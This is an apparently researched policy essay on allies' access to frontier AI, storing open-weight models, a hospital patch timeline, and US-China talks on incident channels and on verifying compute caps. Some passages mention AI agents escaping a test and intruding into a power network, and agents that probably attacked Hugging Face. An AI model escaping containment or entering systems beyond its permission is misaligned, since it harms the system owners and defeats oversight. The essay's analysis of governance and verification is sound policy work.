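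A hospital security team in an allied country can lose its best tool the day Washington issues an order, while attackers don't need permission to use theirs. French President Emmanuel Macron warned in June that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

In an August 2026 paper, Woodward and Rogoyski say they don't think most countries should respond by trying to train a frontier model. A single training run could cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the country would have to keep spending to keep up. Britain has a strong research base, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski instead propose combining cheaper measures.

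The first option is a negotiated guarantee of access. Allied governments would ask the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult them in advance, exempt them from restrictions and offer some remedy if it cuts them off. The concessions they make in return would be mostly political, as the Emirati terms suggest. Allies have some bargaining power, because American developers want customers in their countries and American chipmakers depend on Dutch lithography machines.

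A guarantee depends on whether a future president is willing to honour it in an emergency. It also requires developers to know in advance which accounts belong to exempt organisations. Anthropic had no way to identify allied users in June, so an exemption for allies would not have kept Fable 5 running. Woodward and Rogoyski ask developers to build a system that identifies exempt accounts, so that allied cyber agencies and hospitals keep access when the general public loses it.

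A country can also run models on computers within its own borders. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, including the server, 64 chips would cost roughly $2 million to $2.6 million. Twenty such installations would cost about $40 million to $50 million, plus buildings, electricity and staff.

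The plan depends on running open-weight models on the domestic computers. The weights cost little or nothing to download, and a country can adapt a model to its language for a few million dollars. A government that stores the weights on its own machines keeps the model whatever happens to the company or website that distributed it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular drills in which an organisation switches from its usual American model to the stored one.

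An open model will be adequate for much defensive work, such as sorting network logs, reviewing code and prioritizing updates. But it trails the best American models at finding and exploiting flaws, as the Kimi K3 assessment found. It is also likely to be Chinese, and China could stop its companies from publishing future models. Washington could also restrict the use of Chinese models, and was reportedly considering this in July 2026. An association of 179 small technology firms wrote to oppose restrictions, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. Those companies sell or build on open models, but their argument that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers' is sound.

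Countries can also pool their money. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster that size at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the hardware alone would cost between $12 billion and $25 billion. By comparison, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000 chips. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. The partners would also have to agree on who uses the machines during a crisis, when every member needs them at once.

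Storing a good open model and paying people who can run it looks like the best value for a small ally, since it costs little and needs no one's permission. Pooling makes more sense for large countries that also want research capacity. Neither replaces access to the best models, so allies will have to keep negotiating for it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country short of money would almost certainly gain more today from improving basic security than from training a model.

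### From a flaw to an allied hospital

Suppose that an American company in Project Glasswing uses Mythos 5 to examine a program that hospitals around the world use to send scans between departments. The program's maker is German, and one of its customers is a hospital in Leeds. The dates are invented, but the stages are typical:

1. On day 0 the model reports a flaw that would let an intruder take over the hospital's server.
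2. By day 5 engineers have confirmed that the flaw is real and told the German maker.
3. On day 35 the maker sends a fix to its customers in every country.
4. On day 36 the British and other Five Eyes cyber agencies warn hospitals to install it.
5. On day 60 the company that supplies the hospital's scanners confirms that they work with the new version.
6. On day 65 the hospital installs it overnight, when few patients need scans.

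The most dangerous period is probably the 30 days after the fix comes out. Attackers can study the fix to work out the original flaw, as Epoch AI's researchers showed with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The hospital can disconnect the program from the internet in the meantime, as the Five Eyes statement recommends, but its staff may then have to move scans by hand.

Britain's lack of access to Mythos 5 doesn't affect this timetable. The hospital benefits from an American company's discovery, and it couldn't rewrite the German program even if it had the model. Most of the delay comes from writing the fix and checking that medical equipment still works.

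Earlier notice would help more. If the scanner company received a trial version of the fix on day 20, it could finish its 25 days of checks by day 45. The hospital could then install the update on day 50, which would cut the dangerous period from 30 days to 15. But more people in more countries would know about the flaw before anyone had repaired it, which would increase the risk of leaks that worries the United States. GOLD EAGLE, the US clearing house, is the obvious place to decide when early notice is worth that risk, but the public can't tell whether it gives allied agencies any.

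The answer is different if the flaw is in a booking system that only British hospitals use. American companies have little reason to examine it, and no fix will come from abroad. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Such searches matter most for software like this. If Washington withdrew the model, Britain could continue with an open model it had stored, but it would probably miss some of the flaws that an attacker with a better model could find.

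## Can the United States and China cooperate on these risks?

Chinese companies build their own frontier models, so China doesn't need Washington's permission to use one. The two governments can offer each other mostly information and restraint, and so far they have exchanged a little information. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. They had published no procedures for any of this.

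### Summits, Geneva and a long pause

Both countries signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but only one of them signed the joint statement at each of the next two summits. In Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Beijing company now called Z.ai joined fifteen other developers in promising to publish safety plans. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Both signed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi a year later, but by then the hosts were focused more on spreading AI's benefits than on its dangers.

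The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports that many on the US side came away dissatisfied, complaining that China had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss frontier models. A few months later, the United States launched its network of AI safety institutes without inviting China.

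In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first specific commitment on AI, and it was easy to make because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. They set up no way to verify compliance, and the agreement does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, which could sway the person who decides.

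Official contact on AI safety largely stopped when Trump returned to office in 2025, and the two governments argued about chips instead. Researchers and companies kept talking, but according to Geopolitechs, the two sides consistently had different priorities. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while the Chinese were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead a discussion of AI safety. The Americans replied that state laws and general consumer protection rules already applied.

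### What the talks of 2026 produced

On 24 April 2026, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing the following month. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview seventeen days earlier, and Geopolitechs calls the model one very important reason AI was on the agenda. This is an inference from the timing, but the motives it suggests make sense. If Washington reviews its own models before release, it will want China to slow down too. If it restricts powerful models while China does not, criminals can get them from China.

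The formal dialogue, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, began during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. China's Commerce Ministry says the two held the first session during those talks and agreed to hold another by the end of November. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also calls it the first, which is true only if the earlier talks in Geneva are not counted.

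After Trump and Xi met in Washington, each government announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The White House called the subject "SI", for super intelligence, but the Chinese State Council called it AI.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives AI a regular slot in front of senior officials. But the same talks cover tariffs, coal and passenger flights, and the current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may end too. Trade officials will also need technical staff beside them to avoid repeating the problems at Geneva.

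American officials described the preparations for November differently. On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would use the next session to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the contacts were technical-level conversations and "still a work in progress", and that there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Six days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service).

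Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious. It said both countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. So it isn't clear whether the two leaders agreed on a rule or only expressed a similar attitude.

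The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have said publicly whether that session took place or whether the incident channel was working. The two leaders had discussed AI in Shenzhen and were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year.

The two militaries have also been discussing older dangers. They met in early November about crisis communications and later that month about unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Incidents involving ships and aircraft are much easier to define than AI incidents, so the AI channel may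 well take longer.

### What would each side have to reveal?

Cooperation is easier when it gives a rival little to exploit.

| Kind of cooperation | What each side reveals | What a rival could gain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | What a model did and which systems it reached | Knowledge of an unrepaired flaw, or of how the victim detected the intrusion | Agreed in September; no published rules |
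| Shared safety methods | How testers measure dangers, and which safeguards work | Test tasks that show how to do harm | Bessent expected an exchange in November |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Suspects, accounts and malicious code | Clues to intelligence sources | On the US agenda since April; no announced programme |
| Limits on development | Chips, data centres, training runs, perhaps weights | Commercial and military secrets | No sign of official negotiations |

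The summer's break-ins illustrate why an incident channel would be useful. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and could not tell whether it was an accident or an attack by the NSA. In a prompt call, American officials could explain whose agent it was, what it had accessed and when the company had shut it down. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries that neither government has a clear way to give the other that assurance.

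Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so there would have been nothing to report over a hotline before then. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff to do it (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the United States, reporting to the federal government still depends mostly on requests and voluntary guidance.

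Experts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a system in either country would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold would spare both sides some embarrassment, but they might then first use the line during a crisis. It would make more sense for technical staff to exchange minor reports regularly and to alert leaders only about the worst cases, such as an intrusion into nuclear command systems.

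An AI hotline would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could also use the hotline to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The call would still be useful if it helped the victim stop the intrusion, but the victim would want logs and other evidence before believing the explanation.

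Sharing safety methods requires less trust at the outset. American experts have suggested starting with red-teaming, assessments of biological risk and limits on what AI agents are permitted to do, none of which requires either side to hand over a model. Testers could compare how many attempts they allow and how they score partial success while keeping the dangerous tasks secret. Some Chinese experts are wary even of this because they think joint testing could be used to gather intelligence about Chinese companies.

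### Criminals and armies

The United States and China both have an interest in preventing criminals from using AI to shut down hospitals and terrorists from using it to get help with a pathogen. Each also depends on the other's controls, since an attacker will use whichever country's model is easier to get. Their interests overlap most clearly in biology, because an outbreak would spread beyond the country the attackers wanted to harm. Both governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would reveal almost nothing about either country's AI.

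Cooperation on hacking is harder, partly because restraint would burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if Chinese companies delayed publishing their weights, they would lose some of the customers they have been winning from American companies. American developers mostly sell access to their models, so they would need to prevent jailbreaks and fraudulent accounts, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

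The other difficulty is that governments employ hackers. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to the Chinese state, so the United States can hardly expect Chinese police to help investigate it. Cooperation is more plausible against ransomware gangs and fraudsters whom neither government protects, if each government is willing to share evidence and can do so without revealing how it got it.

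The United States and China each want a military advantage over the other, and that includes better weapons, such as models that can break into an enemy's network. Bessent said in the same interview that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking an advantage. He has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A rule could let a commander approve a whole operation and leave the software to choose hundreds of targets, or it could require the commander to approve each strike. Requiring approval for each strike is much more demanding, and an army that does so will worry that its enemy does not.

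Geopolitechs suggests that AI guardrails might resemble the Obama-era cyber understandings. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which both wanted to continue, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A pledge not to use AI against hospitals or power grids in peacetime could work in the same limited way. It would be more useful than a promise about "any military decisions", because a victim can tell when somebody has attacked a power grid.

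### What would inspectors have to check?

A limit on development requires a way for each side to verify that the other is complying. Inspectors would have to account for chips, large training runs and the models that companies use or sell.

The United States and China could begin by counting advanced chips, since the few companies that make them keep records. But smuggling has already made the count unreliable. Even by Epoch AI's low estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill nearly three frontier training clusters. China would have to declare chips that it officially never received, and American inspectors would have no reliable total to compare with the declaration. Software can now show which country some chips are in, but not what they are computing.

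Large training runs are partly visible from outside the data center. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly a month and would draw about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines at a site that size, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To determine that, inspectors would need access to the operator's records, or chips that log their own work in a form the operator cannot falsify. Researchers have proposed such chips, but the millions already in use were not built to do this.

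A slower training run is easier to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories, and would need about 19 months for the same 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing every eight months, two years from now the same cluster could train an equally good model in about ten weeks. Inspectors who can find every large data centre today would therefore have to look for ever smaller ones, or accept that a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models each year.

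Publicly available models are the easiest to check, at least for the Americans. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without needing Beijing's permission, and anyone can download and examine an open-weight model. Chinese testers can't download the best American models because their weights are secret. Neither side can test a model that the other uses only internally.

More thorough checks would conflict with secrecy. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts would probably regard deep inspection of weights, code and training data as a red line, while promises that rest on outside tests alone would be hard to enforce. American companies already fear that China will steal their weights, so they would hardly welcome deep inspection either. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model, so those checks are the most likely to be accepted, though they are also the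 easiest to evade.

### Agreements to limit frontier AI

Finke examines a possible treaty in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. At the rate of improvement assumed above, a developer still using 10²⁶ operations after four years would get the performance that today requires 64 times as much computing. The signatories would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities constant.

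Finke focuses mainly on how such an agreement would end, which most proposals neglect. He looked at eight earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave early.

Every option for ending the cap has problems. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments may not accept its judgement and companies would lobby it. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

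He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to match the signatories, and he argues that they should be able to leave before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods.

I think Finke undervalues verification. He ranks it below national sovereignty and accuracy (whether the conditions for relaxing the cap track the real danger). His ranking assumes that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. The United States and China are far from that situation. For now, neither would accept an accurate condition if it had to take the other's word that the condition had been met.

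A government could also show restraint without a treaty. A rival can't observe a training run that never happened, so the gesture has to be visible and involve a sacrifice. A country could let foreign testers examine a model before release, or leave a finished data centre without power for a set period. Even then, the rival may attribute the gesture to another motive. Beijing visibly slowed its own companies by discouraging them from buying H200 chips, but many Americans saw this as a drive for self-reliance. A gesture is more convincing when the government announces its purpose in advance and invites the other side to check it.

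### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear arms control began after both superpowers had been badly frightened. Finke cites an account in which John F. Kennedy saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. Geopolitechs suggests Mythos may be frightening governments in a similar way, but so far they have responded by talking and have not accepted inspectors.

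Missiles were also easier to count than AI models are. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, and the two countries did not agree to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Remote surveillance caught at least one large violation, an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk that American satellites spotted in 1983 and Moscow admitted was a breach six years later. Satellites can also spot large data centres, but they can't detect a copied file of model weights.

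A cap on frontier AI would also have powerful opponents in both countries, because private companies own the models and sell them to millions of customers. Warheads belonged to governments and earned no money, and scrapping some did not deprive any hospital or bank of a service. An AI cap would also need more frequent revision than a missile treaty, which could stand unchanged for ten years. If the current rate held, the computing needed for a given level of AI would fall to less than a thirty-thousandth of its starting amount over that period.

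By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear arsenals, so a freeze left neither far behind. But the United States now leads China in AI by perhaps seven months, and equal limits on new training could keep China in second place. Beijing would want something in return for accepting such limits, most likely access to chips.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, but its record is discouraging. It covers knowledge and equipment that also have civilian uses, the laboratories are easy to hide, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

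The comparison works best for the modest early steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, years before they limited any missiles. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Neither step needed inspectors or trust in the other side's intentions, because both governments wanted to avoid an unintended war. The AI incident channel is a similar step, and the agreement creating it could use the 1971 wording almost unchanged.

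### What the United Nations can do

China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said so in September when asked whether talks with Washington were enough, though he also welcomed those talks (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Geopolitechs adds that an exclusive arrangement with Washington could damage Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries.

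In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly report on AI's risks and benefits, which can inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments together to discuss AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a company or bind a state, and their remit excludes military uses.

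The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and its officials have rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. Rubio expressed the general attitude in November: "We don't work for the global order." The panel could still be useful to both countries. If its experts agreed on what the evidence shows, American and Chinese officials could argue from the same facts without either side having to accept the other's findings. The panel probably can't learn much about the newest models, because it can't require developers to provide them.

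### Cheating and catching up

American sceptics fear that China would sign a limit, ignore it in secret and use the delay to catch up. They can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme as a precedent. They can also point out that employees, journalists or a court could expose an American company that broke the rules, while a Chinese state project would face much less of that risk.

If both countries agreed to stop frontier training, the United States would have little time to detect cheating. As a rough example, suppose it is seven months ahead when the pause begins, and China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States needs four months to withdraw from the agreement and resume training, it has to detect the cheating within three months to keep any lead. Proof of a serious breach might let it withdraw sooner, but gathering proof takes time. I doubt it could count on finding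 a well-hidden project that quickly with today's methods.

Chinese sceptics also have doubts. They fear that Congress or a later president would abandon the deal, and that Washington would then use China's disclosures as evidence that China had not complied. Some also think the United States tends to seek talks when its lead is small and apply pressure when its lead is large. Chan thinks nearly the opposite, that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more room to approve talks. On either view, talks could end if the perceived size of the lead changed.

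These objections are strong against a cap on training, which Chan considers very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but much weaker against other forms of cooperation. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone's research, so neither country can use it to catch up. A country that lies about its testing methods gains very little. If both countries screen DNA orders honestly for a year before one stops, the world still benefits from that year of screening. Even a weak limit on training might be better than none if the alternative is a race in which both sides cut precautions, but only if each side could withdraw before a cheating rival overtook it.

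Chip controls could provide some of that protection. A Chinese project that broke a training cap would still be short of computing power, so it would advance more slowly than calculated, and the United States would have more time to detect it. But in exchange for signing, Beijing would most want an end to those controls.
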